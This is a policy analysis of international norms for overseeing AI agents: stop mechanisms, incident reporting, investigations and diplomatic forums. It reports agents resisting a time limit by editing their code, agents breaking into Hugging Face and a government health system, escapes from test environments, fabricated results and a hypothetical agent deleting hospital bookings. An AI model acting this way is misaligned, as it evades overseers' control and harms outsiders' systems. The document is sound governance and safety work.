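The user should be able to stop their own agent. Whenever a deployer's agents are running, the deployer should have someone on duty who can stop all of them without asking a manager. Banks and websites can refuse an agent's requests, which protects them even if nobody at the deployer answers. The developer or cloud host can close the deployer's account as a last resort, but that may also cut off agents that are working properly.

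People must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A stop should therefore work from outside the model, by ending the program that runs it. It should also cancel the agent's credentials, because another copy might still be running on a different machine.

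People are too slow to trigger every stop themselves. IMDA suggests that a high-priority alert might pause the agent until someone has reviewed the alert, while lesser alerts wait for a scheduled review. A false alarm would then briefly delay the pump manufacturer's order for bearings. As a starting point, a norm could require agents in tier 3, which take actions that are hard to undo, to stop within one minute of a person's order and immediately on a few automatic triggers. Deployers could revise the one-minute limit once they had test results.

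Stopping an agent partway through a job can itself cause damage. For example, the agent might have placed an order but not paid for it, or moved only half the records from one database to another. For each kind of job, the deployer should decide beforehand whether the agent finishes the current step, undoes it or freezes it for a person to complete. Whoever takes over needs a list of unfinished jobs so that, for example, a purchasing manager knows to call the supplier about an unpaid order. They also need the skill to continue by hand, and IMDA warns that staff may lose this skill as agents take over routine work.

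The stop must also reach any agents the first one has started. IMDA notes that current identity systems do not work well when agents create sub-agents, so the deployer may not know where all of them are. One remedy is to give each sub-agent a five-minute credential that renews only while the original job is active, so that even a sub-agent nobody can find loses access soon after the job is stopped. This is less effective for an agent run by another company, because that agent may have its own accounts. The deployer can withdraw the authority it gave the agent and alert the company's contact, but cannot switch the agent off.

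Deployers should test all this before launch, after any change to the model or its tools, and perhaps every three months for tier 3 agents. Some tests should be unannounced and at night. Each test should include a half-finished job and at least one sub-agent, and testers should record the time from the stop command to the last action. Testing on live systems is disruptive, so a company could stop one small group of agents at a time. Without tests, it might discover during an emergency that the stop no longer works because somebody changed a password.

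### Singapore's framework and Article 14

The two most useful official texts for a drafter are Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version of the framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The revision added advice to monitor reviewers' rejection rates and response times. The EU text in the table is the European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026.

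| | Singapore's framework | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding once it applies |
| Systems covered | Any AI agent that an organisation deploys | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not they are agents |
| Main responsibility | The deployer | The provider, which builds in oversight or specifies measures for the deployer |
| When a person must approve | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when behaviour is unusual | No general rule, but two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification |
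| Stopping | Pause, termination and fallback, depending on the alert | A "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state |
| Over-reliance on AI | Training, and audits of reviewers' decisions | Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency |

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Even then, an AI agent that buys bearings would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

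Singapore's text is the better guide to when a person must approve an agent's action, and Article 14 is clearer about what stopping an agent should achieve. Neither sets a maximum workload for reviewers, a time limit for stopping or a schedule of tests. An international norm could add all three without contradicting either text, so a company following the norm would also be preparing for the EU's deadline.

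The texts also differ over who should make the final decision. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) finds that Singapore firmly favours deployers, while the EU leans towards providers. He argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should decide. Wang is promoting his own system for recording such decisions, but his argument has merit, since a developer in California cannot know whether a factory needs 500 bearings. The argument fails when somebody else bears the consequences, as happened to the customer an agent removed from a gym's waiting list. Deployers should therefore have no authority over an outsider's bookings, money or records unless the outsider has agreed.

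### Blame without power

Suppose one of the 42 reviewers approves a fraudulent payment, her 420th request of the day. The company can produce a record that she approved it. But she didn't choose the one-minute limit or the number of agents, and she may not have had the authority to pause them.

Passi and Singh call people in her position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The same can happen to customers. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT, it assured users that they were "always in control", which in Passi and Singh's view casts the user as responsible. They argue that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

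This objection is convincing against any norm that requires only a named person and a signature. It doesn't justify removing people, and Passi and Singh think human oversight will always be necessary. They want companies to assign it only to staff with enough time, training, authority and expertise. The AI Act also requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes.

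A norm can go further by placing the duty on the company. Reviewers should be able to refuse a request or stop an agent without being penalized, even if they are wrong. A reviewer's approval should not excuse a company that gave her too little time to judge. An inspector could compare the workload records with the results of the planted-error tests, and ask what happened to the last few employees who stopped an agent. National employment and liability law would still decide whether a company could dismiss a reviewer or a court could hold her responsible.

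Nobody knows how often employers shift blame in this way. Passi and Singh's fieldwork took place in a laboratory where scientists study agents' mistakes as their job, which is very different from an approval queue. Supervising an agent is also harder for a private person who runs one at home, because no employer shares the work. That person depends mostly on the developer's default settings, so an agent sold to the public should ask for approval before taking irreversible actions unless its user deliberately turns these requests off.

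## Reporting incidents and responding across borders

Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made to someone else's system, and the owner of that system may not know that anything is wrong. The deployer has to tell the owner, then the authorities, and then other companies whose agents might fail in the same way. The table sets out one way to do this, with suggested deadlines that run from the moment someone has good reason to suspect a serious incident.

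| Step | Who acts | By when | What may stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The deployer, the developer or an affected outsider | Continuously | What sets off the alarms |
| Contain | The deployer, or the cloud host if the deployer does not respond | One minute for tier 3 agents; one hour for a host that receives a justified request | How the stop works |
| Warn those affected | The deployer, or the host if only the host can identify them | 4 hours | Other victims' names |
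| Notify authorities | The deployer and the developer, each in its own country | 24 hours, with a fuller report after 72 | Most of the report, but only from the public |
| Share technical signs | The developer and the authorities | 72 hours, or sooner if the harm is spreading | The victim's name, and any flaw that nobody has repaired yet |
| Investigate | People the developer did not choose | 30 days for basic facts, a year for causes | Trade secrets and personal data, but not from the investigators |
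| Publish lessons | The investigators | With each report | Working methods of attack |

Technical signs are details that let others recognise the same problem, such as the internet addresses an agent used or the text of a prompt injection. They also show attackers what worked, so developers should send them first to the operators who need them.

OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the Hugging Face intruders until 20 July. If a 24-hour deadline had started only then, OpenAI's first notice would have been due on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Starting the deadline as soon as a company suspects its agents were involved will produce some mistaken reports, so the first notice should be short (what happened, when, whether it is still going on and whom to call), and the company should be able to correct it without a penalty.

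Deployers should notify those affected before the authorities, because a hospital that gets a call can disconnect a system in minutes, while a ministry would first have to identify the hospital. A deployer may also have to make several rounds of calls as it discovers who else was affected. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that its agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

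### What should trigger a report

Requiring reports only after actual harm is the easiest rule to apply, but it misses early warnings. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A rule limited to actual harm would probably not have covered this incident, even though an agent under test had entered a foreign government's health system.

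A broad trigger has the opposite problem. Suppose agents in one country depart from their instructions a million times a year. In 3,000 of these cases, an agent enters an outsider's system, defeats an attempt to stop it, or avoids causing major harm only by luck. In five of those 3,000, the agent does cause major harm. The office that receives the reports has ten analysts, who can each read ten reports a day.

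| Trigger | Reports a year | Time to read them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm | 5 | Less than a day | The office never hears of 2,995 warnings |
| Major harm, serious loss of control or near miss | 3,000 | 30 working days | The analysts have time to follow up |
| Any departure from instructions | 1,000,000 | About 45 years | The five worst cases sit unread among the rest |

The middle option works only if drafters define its terms tightly. "Loss of control" could describe any agent that tries a forbidden command, even if the software blocks it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and The Decoder reports that the report's 44 incidents range from escapes from test environments to made-up results. Unlike most made-up results, an escape that reaches somebody else's computer justifies a phone call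 that night.

"Near miss" is harder to define, because nearly every blocked action could have caused harm. One workable test is to ask what prevented the harm. If a hospital's agent tries to delete prescriptions and its permissions block the deletion, the safeguard worked and a log entry is enough. If the agent does delete them and a nurse happens to have a printout, only luck protected the patients, and the hospital should report a near miss.

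Deployers could report the remaining events as quarterly totals, along with the amount of work their agents did. The office could then calculate a failure rate without needing a separate report for each event. Some companies will classify serious events as minor to avoid the phone call, so the office would need to check a sample of their logs.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

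Existing laws mostly have narrow triggers, and they differ in whether they cover agents that a developer uses internally.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Doubtful before the model is on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the system is high-risk |
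| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Hospitals, cloud hosts and other important services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, a month for a final report | Yes, if they seriously disrupt the service |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so near misses don't count. The rules for high-risk systems will also cover little until December 2027, when the first postponed duties begin. The Act generally excludes models used for research and prototyping before they reach the market. That probably excludes at least one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, which was an unreleased research prototype.

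California's law, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use of models. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from that use. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts even without an injury if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the Hugging Face agents met that description. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

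An ordinary deployer outside the sectors that NIS2 covers has almost no duty to report incidents under these laws. The reports go to European or Californian authorities, which have no general duty to share them with other governments, such as those of South Korea or Ghana.

### What made reporting work in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

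The United States responded by creating a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Without these limits, people could escape punishment for deliberate violations by reporting them.

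Independent investigation is just as important. Under the rules of the UN's aviation agency, the country where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. Investigators aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year, and the deadlines for agents in the first table are based on these targets. In the United States, the investigating board does not regulate airlines, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to stay silent. Other airlines and manufacturers can read the findings and change their practices.

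AI has only parts of this system. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but a company that reports a near miss has no comparable protection. No permanent body has both the expertise and the legal power to investigate any serious agent incident. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised incident summaries from 2027. These will be useful but are unlikely to give engineers enough detail to fix the underlying problems.

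Aviation's methods also have limits when applied to AI agents. A pilot who reports anonymously to NASA is hard to identify among many thousands, but nearly all prominent agents run on models from three companies, so readers could often guess which developer an anonymous report was about. Aircraft investigations can also take months, and thousands of copies of a faulty agent may still be running during an investigation that long. For agents, warning other operators quickly therefore matters more than the final report.

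### Independent investigation of causes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. Under the proposal, independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents.

The researchers would first establish what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. To find the cause, they could then run the same models in similar situations to see if the behaviour recurred, and use automated classifiers to count how often similar behaviour appeared in the training data. The most demanding method is an ablation test, in which the developer retrains a model without part of the data. If the behaviour disappears, that part probably contributed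 to it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

METR got much less than this at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that three researchers spent six days on site and took no payment from OpenAI. Their inquiry did not cover earlier episodes during training or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR could establish a good deal about what the agents did, but it had far less opportunity to find out how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent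 it from happening again.

The proposal also depends on companies giving the researchers access. Even the US Senate had trouble getting answers from OpenAI. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, according to the subcommittee's chairman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify in September. A norm could be that developers agree on terms of access before any incident and a public body chooses investigators from an approved list. METR would be an obvious candidate, but it should not be the only one, since it also evaluates these companies' models and needs their cooperation to do so.

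METR's questions focus on the model. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) argues that the government should examine systemic failures, which would include how a company staffs its security team and who can halt a test. Investigators should examine both, because what the model learned and a neglected alarm would need separate fixes.

### An agent in one country, a hospital in another

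Suppose a billing company in country A uses an agent to remove duplicate records for its clients. The agent runs on a server rented from a cloud host in country C. At two o'clock on Monday morning, the agent finds an old login in a shared file. It uses the login to enter the appointment system of a former client, a hospital in country B, and deletes 12,000 bookings that it mistakes for duplicates. The hospital's log shows a valid login from an internet address belonging to the cloud host.

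| When | Without a shared norm | With a shared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7:00 | The hospital finds the bookings missing and blocks the login | The same |
| Monday, 9:00 | It fills in the host's complaint form and gets an automatic reply | It calls the host's emergency contact, who identifies the customer and preserves the records |
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent is still working through old logins | The billing company hears from the host and stops the agent |
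| Tuesday | Police in B open a case against an unknown hacker | The authorities in A and B have both received notices and compare them |
| Thursday | A second hospital loses its bookings | The developer has warned other deployers about agents that use logins they find in files |
| After a month | The host deletes its logs | Investigators publish the basic facts |
| After six months | Authorities in C send B the customer's name, but the logs are gone | The inquiry into causes continues |

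Country B would lead the inquiry because the harm happened there, and Countries A and C and the developer's home country could send representatives. The hospital would learn who had deleted its bookings but not the names of the billing company's other clients. Patients would learn that their appointments had been deleted, regardless of what else stayed confidential.

The norm protects the second hospital but doesn't help the first one's 12,000 patients, who depend on whether that hospital kept a recent backup. A competitor could also abuse the norm by pretending to be a hospital to get an innocent company's agents stopped. The host should therefore call back on the hospital's published number, and pause the agent without closing the whole account.

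If country C stayed outside the norm, the host might never answer. The billing company could still discover the deletion in its own logs, because the agent had used an unapproved login, and it would then have four hours to warn the hospital. But if the company did not check its logs, it would not learn of the deletion, and B would again have to wait for C.

### The channel between the United States and China

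The same accident would be more dangerous if A were the United States and B were China, or the reverse, because the hospital's government might mistake it for an attack. In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for such cases. It is described in the White House's text as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text has "AI" instead of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

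"SI" (super intelligence) and "AI" may differ only in wording. But if American officials took "super intelligence" literally, the channel would exclude the ordinary agents that cause most accidents.

Neither text gives much more detail, and EconoTimes notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That description does not settle which government should notify the other when an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model, or when the server is in a third country. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, also began without an agreed list of incidents. The two governments did not promise until 1971 to notify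 each other immediately of accidents that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

The channel does not appear to be operating yet. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described it as something a dialogue in Shenzhen would create. When the two presidents met there on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent afterwards announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced since that the channel is open. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami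 in mid-December.

Even with a working hotline, a government can share only what it knows. In most cases, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to a state office, which is far too long to wait before calling Beijing. The message also has to be believable, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. An alert would be more convincing if it included details the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and a time by which it would stop. If the deletions stopped by that time, officials in Beijing would at least know that someone in Washington had the agent under control.

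## Choosing a forum and building on existing agreements

The incident channel between the United States and China would not help a hospital in Ghana if a Dutch company's agent deleted the hospital's bookings. Many more governments and companies would have to accept the same text, and they need a forum where they can agree on it. A drafter could take the text to a small group of leading states, the United Nations or technical standards bodies, collect signatures for a wider declaration, or ask companies to commit themselves. Governments and companies tried all of these routes in 2026. The declarations they produced deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and contain very little about what an agent may do once deployed.

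### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems that recently got around test safeguards and entered real systems without permission, but does not use the word "agent".

The leaders call for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

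The Call contains requests but no deadlines, so a signatory that has no incident reporting a year from now will not have broken a promise. Testing also becomes mandatory only when a law requires it, and none of the signatories commits to passing one.

Testing agents before deployment is not enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and deployers may widen an agent's access after launch. A drafter could build on the Call by asking for a review before an agent first reaches a real system and whenever its access grows.

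*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. The Call is still open to other leaders. Its signatories come from an unusually wide range of regions, but they do not include the United States or China, where most developers of agents are based.

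### The Paris Declaration

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a longer text seven weeks later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November. It cites the Call as groundwork and goes further by including promises from the companies.

The firmest promise is that developers will have a mechanism for switching off any model operations "within their control", even when they are still training the model or using it only in-house. That would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose models ran on OpenAI's own machines throughout. But the promise doesn't require developers to test the mechanism and sets no time limit, so a developer that took a day to stop its agents could still claim to comply. The words "within their control" also exclude open-weight models running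 on someone else's servers.

The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models for misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could fill some of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in developers' safety information. Developers promise strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect where no authority has done so. They promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate", wording that a company could use to refuse them access.

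The wording on alerts gets weaker as it gets more specific. The signatories are "committed to" information sharing and early warning in general, but they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A hospital that lost its bookings could not cite this wording to get an answer from a cloud host.

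Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. But like the Call, the declaration never mentions agents by name, and its specific promises come from policy makers and developers. Nothing in the declaration would lead the pump manufacturer to cap its agent's spending, give the agent an identifier or keep its logs.

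Five of the nine governments had already signed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not. Germany, Singapore and the European Commission signed the Call but are not on the Paris list, which the Dutch government published the day after the signing. The United States, China and India are on neither list.

The company signatories partly make up for this. Nearly all prominent agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the first two signed. So did Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. A Korean customer can therefore hold OpenAI to a public promise that the US government has not made. But Google did not sign, and neither did Meta or any Chinese developer.

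### The United Nations

Two days after the Call was launched, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

All four invited speakers wanted better incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for rapid classification of incidents and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security,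 and common tests for loss of control and misuse. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue suggested mandatory sharing of agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did.

Delangue's proposal would help investigators most, but full traces expose private data and trade secrets, so only investigators appointed to a particular incident should receive them.

China's developers were also missing here. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reported beforehand that both firms were expected to brief the Council. But 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, list only Bengio and the heads of three American companies as invited speakers.

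The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. France's foreign minister urged states to write them together within the UN. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide for itself how people control AI, as 尚 and 谭 report. The United States and Russia can both veto a Security Council resolution, so binding rules on agents are very unlikely to come from the Council. Liberia's ambassador, who wants the Council to act before a disaster, based his case on technology that affects "war-fighting, sovereignty, and geopolitical stability", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Most agent failures, such as one that results in five thousand unwanted bearings, affect none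 of these and would not be a matter for the Council anyway.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in this year's general debate at the UN General Assembly, up from five four years ago, the Center on International Cooperation notes. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Assembly has no veto, so it could adopt such a framework over American objections, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026) points to two obstacles to a UN role: the rivalry between the United States and China, and the fact that most AI capability belongs to competing private companies.

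The UN has been more useful for establishing facts. Its scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face intrusion only ten weeks after the attack ended.

### What the main governments want

**The United States** opposes global control of AI but cooperates on narrower matters. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Yet two American agencies signed the six-agency guidance on agents, NIST is working on agent identity, and the White House agreed to the incident channel with Beijing. The United States seems to object to an institution with authority over American companies. A drafter who wants it to take part should therefore offer definitions, formats and contact points, and leave enforcement to each country.

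**China** argues for shared global governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony" and called for more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies, The News International reports. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. This position suits China because its developers publish many open-weight models, while its rival leads in closed ones. It is unclear from this position whether China would open its own developers to foreign evaluators.

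China's domestic rules cover agents unevenly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. They would cover a consumer assistant that books train tickets, but generally not an agent that a factory uses only for its own purchasing. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, but these labels show how a text or picture was made and can't replace an agent identifier. According to Zhang, on 14 September 2026 the authorities released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which updates the official classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative measures.

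A norm could fit alongside these rules if it covered how agents act but not what they may write. European and Chinese officials are unlikely to agree on what political content to allow, but both have reason to want an agent to stop when its deployer orders it to.

**The European Union** already has binding law, so it mainly wants a norm that does not contradict the AI Act. Von der Leyen's signature on the Call also means the Commission supports mandatory testing and a possible new institution, nearly the opposite of the American position. The EU and the United States could still accept the same incident form, which European providers would send because the law requires a report and American companies would send because they had promised to.

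**Smaller states** mostly ask for access to AI and expertise as well as protection. Liberia's ambassador warned against both over-regulation and under-regulation. Kenya and South Africa signed a Call for governments to reduce risks without widening the gap between countries, and Sierra Leone signed another text in Paris. Neither text includes a funding pledge. The most concrete recent offer is from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who has said he will open the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute to other countries.

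The scope of the reported Trump–Xi understanding on military AI is unclear. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC at one point that it covers "any military decisions" and at another that it covers only "major" military actions.

### Smaller groups and the G20

A small group can move quickly, and two friendly governments can agree a joint statement in weeks. Three days after the signing in Paris, the UK and Norway agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance, among other subjects. However, neither country hosts the developers of the models that most agents use.

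The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, includes the United States. In 2023 its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code recommends testing systems, managing risks throughout their life and sharing information about incidents. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code.

This process could be extended to agents without a new code of conduct. The OECD could ask which tools an agent can use by default, which actions need a person's approval, how long it takes to stop the agent, and how many serious incidents occurred per million sessions. Buyers could compare companies' answers because the questions would be the same for all of them. The weaknesses are that developers report on themselves, ordinary deployers do not report at all, and China is outside the G7.

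The G20 includes both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

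The guardrails on intervention and incident reports could easily be written for agents. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States can remove any sentence that looks like global governance. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" hours after Trump told the same audience he would resist attempts to rein AI in. A compact that both presidents could sign would probably be short.

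### Joint testing and technical standards

The network of government AI institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran a joint exercise to test agents in 2025. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. Singapore led tests in several languages of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The UK led tests of hacking ability. Both groups tested a mix of open-weight and closed models on tasks from public test sets.

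The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to rank the models. They found that testers need to read an agent's steps as well as its final result, because an agent can pass or fail for the wrong reason. People also had to check the verdicts of AI judges. These results do not show how safe any agent is, and the models are now old. But the exercise did show that Kenya and Japan can run the same test, and a shared certificate would depend on countries being able to do this. The Paris signatories recognise the network as a way to make evaluation results more comparable.

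NIST and the ITU are slow, but they remain the obvious forums for identifiers and logs because engineers need more detail to build software than a summit declaration provides.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) doubts that any collection of such texts will be enough. It examines OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on one's own machine. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, though only about 12% were active during the study period. Over 135,000 OpenClaw installations in 82 countries were exposed to the public internet. Ruan argues that even if everyone followed the EU AI Act, Singapore's framework, a Council of Europe treaty, NIST's initiative and a set of Berkeley guidelines, these would still not govern agents that find each other online without a central organiser. Some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed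 person in charge.

He measures the gap by checking OpenClaw's surroundings for 64 functions that he thinks a viable society needs, and finds at most 19% of them. That number depends heavily on his choice of a sociological theory from the 1950s, and a purchasing agent does not need some of the functions, such as moral education. The gap is still a practical problem, because the pump manufacturer cannot learn from five texts, each covering one organisation's duties, whom to call when a stranger's agent misbehaves. A norm for current agents could connect these organisations through a contact for every agent and a common incident notice.

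### The companies' own proposals

Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight. On 29 September, the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but by the end of November their leaders were asking for laws.

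VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, describe statements made on 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the laboratories, and government authority to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on AI capabilities, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global agreement on human control.

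Most of this concerns how companies build models, but Amodei also proposes a deployment rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The rule would limit what a company's internal agents may work on, though outsiders would find compliance hard to check.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If an audit cost €100,000 per model, a developer with one model family would pay once and spread the cost over thousands of customers, while a manufacturer that had adapted 40 small models for its factories would pay €4 million.

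Sacks is right about rules that treat every model alike. His objection is much weaker against duties that depend on access, since most of those 40 models might only sort documents and would need no audit.

The companies can also do some of what they are asking for without Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree on an incident notice and exchange emergency contacts within weeks. Limits on capability are different, because a company that adopts them alone may fall behind.

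### Which route to take

| Route | Speed | States that host leading developers | Legitimacy | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of states, such as the G7 | Months | The United States can join; China is usually outside | Weak beyond the members | Moderate |
| Wider declaration, such as the Call or Paris | Weeks to months | Neither the United States nor China has signed | Better, especially with African and Asian signatories | Low |
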